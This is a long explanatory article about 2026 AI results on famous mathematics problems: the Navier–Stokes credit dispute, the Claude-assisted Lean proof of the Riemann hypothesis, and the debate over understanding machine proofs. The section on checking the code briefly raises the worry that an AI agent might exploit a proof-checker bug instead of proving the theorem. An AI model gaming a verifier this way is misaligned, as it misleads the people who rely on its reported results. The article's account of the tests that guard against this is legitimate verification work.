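This statement is narrower than the earlier concession it seems to withdraw. It covers only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's, and only since about 9 July. That period includes the August breakthrough, the work OpenAI would have gained most from seeing, but not the earlier months of slower work. Neither statement came with training records that an outsider could check.

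OpenAI's policies don't settle the question either. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* explained that the company does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out of training. Live Science could not establish which kind of agreement covered Buckmaster.

The proofs are weak evidence about whether there was a leak. Scientific American reported from the briefing that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's, whereas OpenAI wrote that the proofs "differ significantly". Similarity would not show a leak, because OpenAI's agents could read the published papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. But two of the four official statements of the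 problem allow a force, so a team that tries all four will assign some agents to that approach.

Differences between OpenAI's proof and the published papers would not clear the company, because the relevant draft may be unpublished. After a first look, Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's proof resembled another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had found but not published. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, which only someone with access to the training data could carry out.

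The evidence that the rumour influenced OpenAI is better, because the company says it did. It is less clear whether the rumour also included a mathematical hint. The original version would have wrongly pointed the agents towards a proof that flows stay smooth. But the economist Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto wrote that OpenAI had pursued a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work". Bryan was defending the company at the time, and he called the insinuation about training data unfair. OpenAI's account mentions only rumours that somebody had solved the problems.

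### What OpenAI gained

Prize money does not explain the run, because OpenAI spent more than $1 million on it and does not intend to claim the prize.

OpenAI's stated reason is that people needed to know how fast AI is advancing and what the next models may be able to do. Some of what it published fits this purpose, such as the number of agents and tokens, which isn't needed to check the theorem. But OpenAI gave no account of how far the agents got on the other five problems, from which the public could have learned at least as much about the model's limits.

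The announcement also advertised a model that customers could not yet buy. OpenAI described the run as an evaluation, prompted partly by a "step change" in the model's performance. Willison thought the company had seen a chance to demonstrate the model's power and had not thought hard about how it would look to beat a team of its own users. OpenAI had few other ways to demonstrate that power, because GPT-6 Astra had nearly reached the top score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, leaving a better model little room to stand out there.

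Famous problems also attract public attention. In July 2026, Alpöge announced that an Anthropic model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when certain maps can be reversed. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that his post had more than 20 million views two days later.

Companies have another reason to work on mathematics besides fame. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, explain that a computer can check formal proofs without human help, so developers can generate endless problems and use the results as feedback in training. Many developers expect the skills learned this way to carry over to other kinds of reasoning. But this does not explain why they would choose a Millennium problem over an obscure lemma, since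 a computer can check a formal proof of either equally well.

Rivalry helps to explain the choice. The best evidence is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had launched the effort after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote. Being curious about a rival's result is not quite the same as wanting to beat it, and the offer of a joint announcement suggests that OpenAI was willing to share at least some of the credit. But if Buckmaster's account of the calls is accurate, OpenAI was unwilling to share credit with an Anthropic employee.

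Solving a Millennium problem may make a company's job offers more attractive to mathematicians, but nobody has shown that it does. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto agreed to join OpenAI shortly after winning a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026. But he made the decision before the Navier–Stokes result, and BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. Alper and colleagues write that companies have attracted mathematicians with well-paid jobs, computing resources and interesting work, at a time when universities are short of money.

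### Anthropic's share offering and the Riemann proof

In Anthropic's case, critics mention investors most often as the audience. In September, before there was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Curran had linked a mathematical announcement to the IPO. Anthropic was still preparing to sell its shares when Alpöge released a proof on 20 November, and a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics could help a company sell them.

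Alpöge wrote that the timing of the announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect" and that he had discussed the timing with Anthropic's leadership, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). So the company's leaders had some part in the timing, and something other than the state of the proof affected it. Alpöge also released his work with Buckmaster on unforced Navier–Stokes that day. Two results of this size are rarely ready on the same date, so he may well have held one back.

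None of this identifies the constraint. It could have been the share offering, but an offering can delay good news as well as hasten it, because US securities law restricts publicity that might increase demand for shares before a sale. Alpöge's words would also fit a promise to a colleague or the time needed for checking. The claim that Anthropic timed the proof to please investors is therefore inferred from the dates, and it is weaker than the case for rivalry at OpenAI, where the chief executive described the motive himself.

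### How the race distorts the evidence

These incentives affect which problems AI systems attempt and which attempts the public hears about. Both matter to anyone judging a system's ability by its successes.

Companies put more effort into well-known problems, especially when somebody has just made progress on them. For example, mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 246 apart, and on 31 August 2026 a preprint by Stadlmann lowered the figure to 240. By 3 and 4 September, according to a timeline Terence Tao posted, various AI companies were racing to announce their own improvements. The number of such results depends partly on what AI can do and partly on where mathematicians have recently made progress.

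The public then sees a filtered sample of the attempts, which Tao calls "severe reporting bias" in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Earlier that year, he told Quanta Magazine that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of solving any given famous problem, independently of the others. If its developer tries 50 of them, the chance of at least one success is

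1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

A far better system that solves 64% of such problems needs only one attempt to have the same chance of a success. If the developers publish only successes, the public may see one solved problem in either case and be unable to tell the two systems apart.

Tao contrasts this with the second round of First Proof, which tested four AI systems on ten research problems with no solutions posted online. Expert referees accepted at least one system's answer to seven of the ten. Because the organizers fixed the list beforehand, the three failures count as much as the seven successes.

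Rumours add a further distortion. Willison compared the Navier–Stokes case with computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to set AI agents searching for it. A rumour about an unpublished proof may likewise lead a developer to spend millions of dollars on computing. If the AI system then succeeds, its success is not independent of the human work, even if no draft leaked, because the developer learned from the rumour that the problem was worth the money.

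Tao worries that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which he said after the announcement would "reverse centuries of traditions of open science". Hiding partial progress would also make AI results harder to judge, because outsiders could not tell how close a problem was to being solved when the AI started on it.

Companies racing to be first also have a reason to announce results before anyone has checked them. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Bubeck, who had also promoted the finds, acknowledged that they came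 from the literature but argued that the search itself was a real achievement. Finding a forgotten proof under a different name can indeed be difficult, but the original post confused this with proving something new.

Complaints about credit continued. In August 2026, three mathematicians objected to OpenAI's presentation of ten results from its Astra model. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, who said one of the results relied on a 2016 paper of his, accused the company of "running roughshod over the work of others". OpenAI promised updates in line with academic practice. Five weeks later, the company was in the dispute with Buckmaster.

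### Why famous problems may still be worth attempting

Some features that make famous problems good advertising also make them useful evidence. The Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the wording of its problems long before today's AI companies existed, so no company could design one to suit its model. Famous problems also attract people to check the answers. Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians had compared the written proof with the Lean version and worked out a simpler argument. Less famous results may go unchecked for much longer. Tao writes that Bloom's website has received dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that in many cases no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for them.

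Famous problems also focus human effort. In an interview with the New York Times, Tao called the Millennium problems "lighthouses" that attract scientists. Such problems can be valuable even to people who fail to solve them. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He made no progress on the theorem, but he noticed that repeatedly taking differences between consecutive nth powers eventually gives the constant n!. For squares, 1, 4, 9, 16 gives 3, 5, 7 and then 2, 2.

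Tao fears losing this benefit. Days before OpenAI's announcement, he compared open problems to steel made before the first atomic explosions, which is free of radioactive traces and can no longer be made. People who struggle with a problem for decades develop methods and train students along the way, and a machine that solves it in private may do neither. He suggested that mathematicians might have to declare some classes of problems off-limits to automated solvers.

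A ban would be hard to enforce and would mean giving up some theorems that people want. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone in the history of mathematics but also raised questions about credit and access to the tools. A company has the strongest case for attempting a famous problem when it publishes enough for others to learn from the attempt, and a correct theorem in Lean does not guarantee that they can. Jim Portegies, who convened the group behind the Leiden Declaration, told Scientific American that commercial interest leads people to "retreat behind closed doors". Google DeepMind, for example, announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three competition problems, but did not publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

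### Proposals to change what counts

Tao mainly proposes giving less credit for being first. His essay divides the solution of a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. These stages used to be so closely linked that a race to find proofs also advanced the later ones. AI weakens the link because it can produce proofs faster than people can absorb them. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

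He therefore wants mathematicians to reward exposition, refereeing and textbook writing more, and the first proof less. He also suggests that a result should be published only if its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attribution. A proof that no human can explain is incomplete by this standard, even if Lean has verified it. Alpöge released his Riemann proof as Lean code without a readable paper, so it would not meet the standard.

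The test would help mathematics more than it would help measure AI. If nobody can explain a verified proof, that is a good reason to keep working on it, but the system has still found a proof. Tao is also asking for patience from companies that gain most by announcing a discovery the week they make it.

The Leiden Declaration, which 16 scholars drafted and the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, addresses such announcements more directly. Alper and colleagues object to publicizing results on "market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate them. They ask researchers to disclose their tools and computing resources and to actively look for and credit earlier work. They also want journals to remain the place where results count as published, and governments to fund laboratories and computing that do not depend on industry.

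OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement three months later met some of these requests, with a full paper, a Lean proof and a partial account of the computing. But the company announced the result before any peer review, and outsiders could not repeat the run because they had no access to the model. Alper and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, writing that mathematicians have no role in corporate decisions comparable to their standing in universities and public policy.

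On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a sharper declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, called it a sign of growing alarm about the gap between the technology industry and mathematics. The declaration gained more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

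Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, declined to sign. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that the meaning of "understanding" has changed before. Mathematicians accept the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, although it fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen expects groups of people to interpret machine proofs in the same way. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the people who wrote the classification could explain their own parts, while readers of a machine proof may have to start from the code.

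## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 175,187 Lean files, totalling 17,374,215 lines, with a four-page note that only outlines the idea. Within a day, the maintainers of Lean and its library confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis. At the end of the month, nobody had written out the whole argument for human readers.

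### What Alpöge released

The archive contains proofs of five theorems. The first is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four concern the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that carry information about primes in regular sequences, such as the primes that end in 7. The generalized Riemann hypothesis states that the nontrivial zeros of these functions also have real part 1/2. Some mathematicians use that name for a claim about a larger family of functions. Alpöge has not proved that claim, though he expects the method to extend further.

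He said he had published no paper because he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument, and because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he thought inappropriate to post. Three days later he called that number a joke, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had deliberately let the text grow. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and he guessed that most of them were unnecessary.

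The length of the code is a poor measure of how difficult the new idea is. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, written for QbitAI, that the final argument takes up only about 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools that the argument needs, many of them from established theories that nobody had yet formalized in Lean.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, some colleagues and Claude released a shorter version of the proof, with about 76,000 lines of code. Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by automatically deleting unused parts, but this removed at most 8%, and the result never compiled. Sernau's group instead wrote the proof anew. In their notice, they call the short version "a rewriting of Levent Alpöge's Lean proof" (*Pruned or Rewritten?*, 2026).

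Jay estimated that the short version would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics by scaling down the 250,000 pages. Starting from 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Neither number is reliable, because compact code may need more explanation per line, but number theorists are used to proofs of a few hundred pages.

### From polynomials to primes

Alpöge says his argument descends from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument about the Riemann hypothesis for function fields. In this version of the hypothesis, polynomials over a finite number system take the place of whole numbers. André Weil had proved it in the 1940s with deep geometry, and Stepanov found an elementary proof for one family of curves.

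An equation y² = f(x), where f is a polynomial and all arithmetic is modulo a prime p, should have about p solutions. There are p possible values of x, and for about half of them f(x) should be a nonzero square, which gives two values of y. The equation defines a curve with its own zeta function, and the Riemann hypothesis for that curve essentially means that the number of solutions differs from p by at most a constant times √p.

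Let N be the number of values of x for which f(x) is a nonzero square. To bound N, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every one of these values. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so N can be no larger than D. This bound is too weak on its own, so he gave the zeros a high multiplicity. A zero at a has multiplicity m if the polynomial is divisible by (x − a)^m, and it then counts as m zeros. Therefore

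mN ≤ D.

Stepanov could do this with a degree D of about mp/2 plus some constant C times p. Dividing by m gives

N ≤ p/2 + C·p/m.

The error shrinks as m grows. With m near √p, the error is about √p, as the hypothesis requires. A similar argument for the values where f(x) is not a square limits the error in the other direction.

This method is difficult to use for ordinary primes because whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of multiplicity. A polynomial has a multiple zero where its derivatives are also zero, and Alpöge compares finding a counterpart to differentiating whole numbers. He and Claude used chains of theta lifts instead.

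A theta function is an infinite sum whose exponents come from squares, such as

θ(t) = 1 + 2e^(−πt) + 2e^(−4πt) + 2e^(−9πt) + …

The theta function has a symmetry, θ(1/t) = √t θ(t), which Riemann used to study the zeta function. Functions with many symmetries of this general kind are called automorphic forms. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another by multiplying it by a theta function of two sets of variables and integrating over one set, which leaves a form in the other. In a chain of theta lifts, each lift is applied to the result of the previous one.

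The argument for primes replaces the number of solutions with the von Mangoldt sum, which adds log p for every power of a prime p up to X. For X = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so the sum is 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7, or about 7.8. For large X the sum is close to X, and the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when the two differ by no more than about √X, apart from logarithmic factors.

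Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts. Alpöge said this was the suggestion that would astonish other mathematicians, then added, "And yet, what else could it be?" The parallel with Stepanov helps explain the remark. A multiplicity of √p reduces an error of order p to one of order √p, so if each lift has the effect of one unit of multiplicity, √X lifts should reduce an error of order X to one of order √X. The hard part is showing that the lifts do have this effect, and readers have to go to the code for that. After a first look, Tao thought the code used the full power of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a broad set of links between number theory and automorphic forms.

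### Checking the code

Eight days before the release, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four tests for AI-generated Lean proofs in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The maintainers applied them and reported the results on 21 November in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the most detailed log of the first day, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

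Buzzard's first test is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge proved the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which number theorists had examined long before there was a proof. Loeffler and Stoll described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The zeta function is infinite at s = 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and the truth of an earlier version of the statement depended on that value, as the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). If the value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Loeffler and Stoll showed that it is about −0.98, and the present statement excludes s = 1.

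Sutherland also connected the theorem with an inequality that involves no zeros. By a result of Guy Robin, the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n above 5,040,

σ(n) < e^γ n log log n,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is about 0.577. Anyone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can look at this much simpler consequence instead.

Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules without an error on the day of the release, so no files were missing and no steps were broken. He then had Lean list the axioms behind the five theorems and found only the three standard ones. The proof therefore contains no "sorry" placeholder and does not assume the hypothesis under another name. To check that the library had not been tampered with, he compared the Mathlib files with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte.

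Code can compile and still prove the wrong theorem under the right name, for example if its author has changed a definition. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the intended statements and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared those statements with Alpöge's theorems and found an exact match.

The last test is whether the proof exploits a fault in the checking software. Lean files can run programs while they compile, and a malicious program might insert a result that the kernel, Lean's core checker, has not examined. Sutherland therefore replayed every module through the kernel, which accepted all 175,187. The proof also exists as a 62-gigabyte export of plain data, which a checker can read without running any of Alpöge's code.

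A replay cannot reveal a bug in the kernel, and such bugs were a concern in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding them, and people had begun to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a proof. Sutherland used several checkers by different programmers, so a bug would have to be common to all of them. One of these checkers, nanoda, is written in another programming language and accepted the export in 28 minutes.

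Breitner's own checker, con-leche, provides a stronger guarantee because it comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That proof relies on ordinary set theory, so con-leche also rules out a flaw in Lean's logic unless set theory is inconsistent. Con-leche accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a little over three minutes.

An older version of con-leche declined the proof because it could not handle one type of definition, and five modules exceeded another checker's time limit until Sutherland raised it. Neither checker found an error. Sutherland used Claude Code to run his tests, but the verdict does not depend on trusting Claude, because his logs and files are public and dozens of other people compiled the archive and produced an identical export.

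The critic Nielsen accepted that the code compiles but denied that it contains a proof. At one point the argument needs a geometric condition, but the code uses one that is always true. Nielsen concluded that the code proves only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself. Schiller (2026) replied in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* that a trivially true step cannot make a valid derivation invalid. For example, a proof that 5 = 2 + 3 remains valid if it first states that 2 = 2.

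Schiller spent 52 hours compiling the archive and then traced the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which the result depends. The code creates the trivial certificate and passes it along, but he found no step that extracts information from it. Nielsen's observation is still useful to anyone reading the code, since it shows that a definition with a geometric name may contain no geometry.

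### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge says he provided the direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains the longest published extracts from his note. In them, he writes that he was combining two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting and guided Claude to the real situation that resembled it. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that the √X suggestion was one of tens of contributions that left him in awe.

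His timeline of the work starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about a "Stepanov determinant", and ends on 16 November with the generalized hypothesis. So the pair seem to have built on a rival company's AI-generated mathematics as well as Stepanov's.

OpenAI's researchers steered the search in the Navier–Stokes run but, by the company's account, supplied no mathematics. Alpöge, a number theorist, supplied the strategy for the Riemann proof. According to Torres, Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes described months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, whereas most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

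This is why the Riemann proof cannot serve as a score for Claude alone. Suppose that a proof requires choosing a workable approach and then carrying it out. A model that finds a workable approach 1% of the time, and can carry out 90% of such approaches, succeeds by itself in

0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%

of its attempts. With an expert who always finds a workable approach, it succeeds in 90%. Another model might find the approach without help almost every time. If each model worked with the expert once and succeeded, the two results would look the same, although one model would be a hundred times better than the other when working alone.

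The evidence about who carried out the approach is much better. Nobody could write 17 million lines of Lean by hand in six weeks, and Alpöge says he has not mastered much of the mathematics they contain, so he can hardly have supplied it. If his account is right, Claude also made at least one of the decisive mathematical choices. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits when Claude gets the credit, but he also gave up credit for the most famous theorem in his field, which mathematicians rarely do lightly. Only a full record of his exchanges with Claude would settle how the ideas arose.

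Claude had already worked on the zeros of the zeta function with less human direction. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is the transcript of a Claude agent that spent three and a half hours on them during the night of 3 August, after another copy of Claude gave it the task. The agent decided that the suggested approach was empty, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not proposed.

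The entry seems to concern a different use of theta lifts, so it may not show that Claude had dismissed the right idea before Alpöge became involved. Alpöge may also have had a stronger model, and OpenAI's result on Stepanov determinants had not yet appeared in August. A fair test would have a saved copy of the November model work without Alpöge, using the same literature and computing power.

### Masullo's 940 pages

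A second manuscript on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, 940 pages long, appeared on the same day. Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for more than a decade without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford had planned to post it a year later but moved the date up because of Alpöge's announcement. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months.

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. It is a separate attempt, so its problems don't affect the Lean proof. If Masullo can repair it, he will have shown that one person could prove the theorem without a machine, and mathematicians will have a proof that its author can explain.

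### Proof and understanding

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable as well as correct. The special value of a proof is that it gives each reader a reason to believe the theorem without taking anybody's word for it. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but other mathematicians can follow the ideas, fix the errors and use the ideas elsewhere. Lean can check a formal proof even if nobody understands any of the ideas in it.

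Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, made a related point about OpenAI's results a week before the Riemann announcement, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that have passed a Lean check, but he regards this belief as an appeal to authority. He does not think he knows that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof.

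By that standard, mathematicians know few of the theorems they use, since nobody has time to study every proof behind a result. A Lean check also requires less trust than a colleague's word, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it without relying on anyone's reputation.

Human experts cannot always be certain that a proof is correct. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack balls, referees spent years on his 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation, and ended up only "99% certain". Hales then led a project that checked the entire proof by computer. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability". The Riemann proof already meets that standard, although no one can explain the proof yet.

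Fukui agrees that the truth of the hypothesis is settled, and he calls the missing explanation an "understanding debt". The disagreement with De Toffoli and Duede is therefore partly about who may use the word "proof". If a proof requires understanding, Alpöge and Claude have not yet given one, but they have still established that the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line.

Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". These theorems needed only the hypothesis to be true, but applying the proof's method to a new problem requires someone to understand why it works. Fukui says that methods spread only through minds. This may be too strong, because an AI system that found a method may be able to reuse it. But if only the AI system can reuse it, people will have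 trouble deciding which problems the method suits.

Specialists also need to understand the argument in detail to judge Claude. Until they do, nobody can say how much of it is new and how much is an enormous, skilful combination of known ideas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Either answer would be impressive, but they would suggest different things about what Claude can do on a problem that needs tools nobody has developed yet.

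Mathematicians have started to explain the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the code himself and used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the guide. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers and two estimates that it proves. It does not prove the upper bound, but reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, for which readers must for now rely on the Lean code. Three days after the communities certified the proof, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to write a readable version.

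Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that this will probably take years. Sernau's group made the code more than a hundred times shorter in only five days, so a readable text may come sooner, but people will still have to learn what is in it.

### What Clay will require

The Clay Mathematics Institute has commented on both AI results. On 11 September, it wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and called its process for awarding the prize "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, is warmer about the Riemann hypothesis but also more demanding. The institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and did not question the verification, but it expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be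 arduous.

Fukui had argued in November that Clay's rules came from a time when nobody could check correctness directly, and that this was no longer true for a problem like this one. The institute agrees that its rules date from a period when formal verification was far less developed, but not that they have lost their purpose. It holds that the rules rest on correctness and on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and that a Lean certificate can supply only correctness.

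The statement doesn't change the rules, but it makes a prize for the code alone very unlikely. Someone will probably have to publish a proof that experts can read, and the two-year waiting period cannot start before then. Navier–Stokes is further along, because OpenAI published a written proof and Lei and Ren have already simplified it.

The institute will also have to decide who deserves the credit if other people write the paper that makes the Riemann proof understandable. The teams that wrote out Grigoriy Perelman's argument got no share of the Poincaré prize, but Perelman understood his proof when he posted it, while Alpöge says he does not yet fully understand his.

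## The problems that stayed open and the results released in bulk

Four Millennium Prize Problems remain open in December 2026: P versus NP, the mass-gap half of Yang–Mills, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. OpenAI's model tried all four in September and solved none. A month later the company released results on 372 problems from across mathematics and, unusually, reported roughly how many problems the model had tried.

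### The four open problems

OpenAI's October release included advances related to three of the five Millennium problems then open, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The three were the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Yam News reported in late November that OpenAI had published partial results on the last two. Of the other two open problems, P versus NP has had no comparable advance, and MathWorld lists an AI-generated construction for the first half of Yang–Mills.

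Mathematicians had long known that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture correctly predicts the number of independent solutions of an elliptic curve when the curve's associated function is nonzero at the relevant point or has only a simple zero there. A "converse" theorem deduces the function's behaviour from arithmetic information about the curve. One of OpenAI's papers proves a converse theorem for curves with a particular kind of rational point, using information at the prime 2. Such theorems normally concern curves with at most one independent solution, and the conjecture is least understood for curves with more.

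The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as described in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of them, on the Hodge conjecture, was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional shapes. These are a standard test case for the conjecture because André Weil had suggested looking among them for a counterexample.

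None of this shows that AI systems cannot solve the four problems. A failed attempt is strong evidence of inability only if a capable system would probably have succeeded. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can solve some problem. If a capable system would finish within the time allowed in 95% of cases, a failure should lower that estimate to about 5%. If it would finish in only 30% of cases, the estimate should fall only to about 41%.

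The other problems had their full share of agents for about two days. If OpenAI had stopped the Navier–Stokes agents after that long, the same model would have failed on a problem it could solve. Companies may have tried the four open problems again since September, but they seldom announce failures.

### Results outside the list

In 2026, AI systems also settled several famous problems that carry no Clay prize. On 20 May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and a Lean version of the disproof came later. The conjecture dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow barely faster than n. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. *OpenAI's Model Solves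 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reported that OpenAI came across the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model and that outside mathematicians reviewed it.

In July, an Anthropic model disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume, is a nonzero constant. Anyone can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two inputs that the map sends to the same output.

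On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was formalized in Lean a day later, and OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem in a five-page paper signed by Claude. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal model built an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

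Three of these four results are counterexamples, as is the Navier–Stokes blowup. But Leech and colleagues found only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument. Readers who saw only the headlines might therefore wrongly conclude that AI systems are mainly good at finding counterexamples.

### What OpenAI released in October

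Reports of the October release give very different totals because some count problems and others count manuscripts. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. The three withdrawals left 719 manuscripts. Totals of 377 and 706 also circulate and are probably counts of problems and manuscripts, respectively, from other dates, since OpenAI keeps revising the collection.

The company says it fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues note that the solved problems include 90 of the 500 that AI models ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics.

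*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says "almost all" did. Neither article gives a number, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check how much help a typical prompt contained.

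The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000, a tiny fraction of what the Navier–Stokes proof cost. The October results are therefore much better evidence than that proof of what one copy of the model can do in an afternoon.

OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the most celebrated result, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". The 199-page proof shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, no nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region at each edge of the strip between 0 and 1, and the region's width shrank toward zero as the imaginary part grew.

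The theorem limits the error in the classical estimate of the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). For x equal to one trillion, that limit is about 32 billion, nearly as many as the 38 billion primes themselves. The full Riemann hypothesis implies a limit of about 28 million. The theorem's bound is therefore of little use at that size, but it gets tighter relative to the number of primes as x grows, and nobody had previously proved a bound with an exponent below 1.

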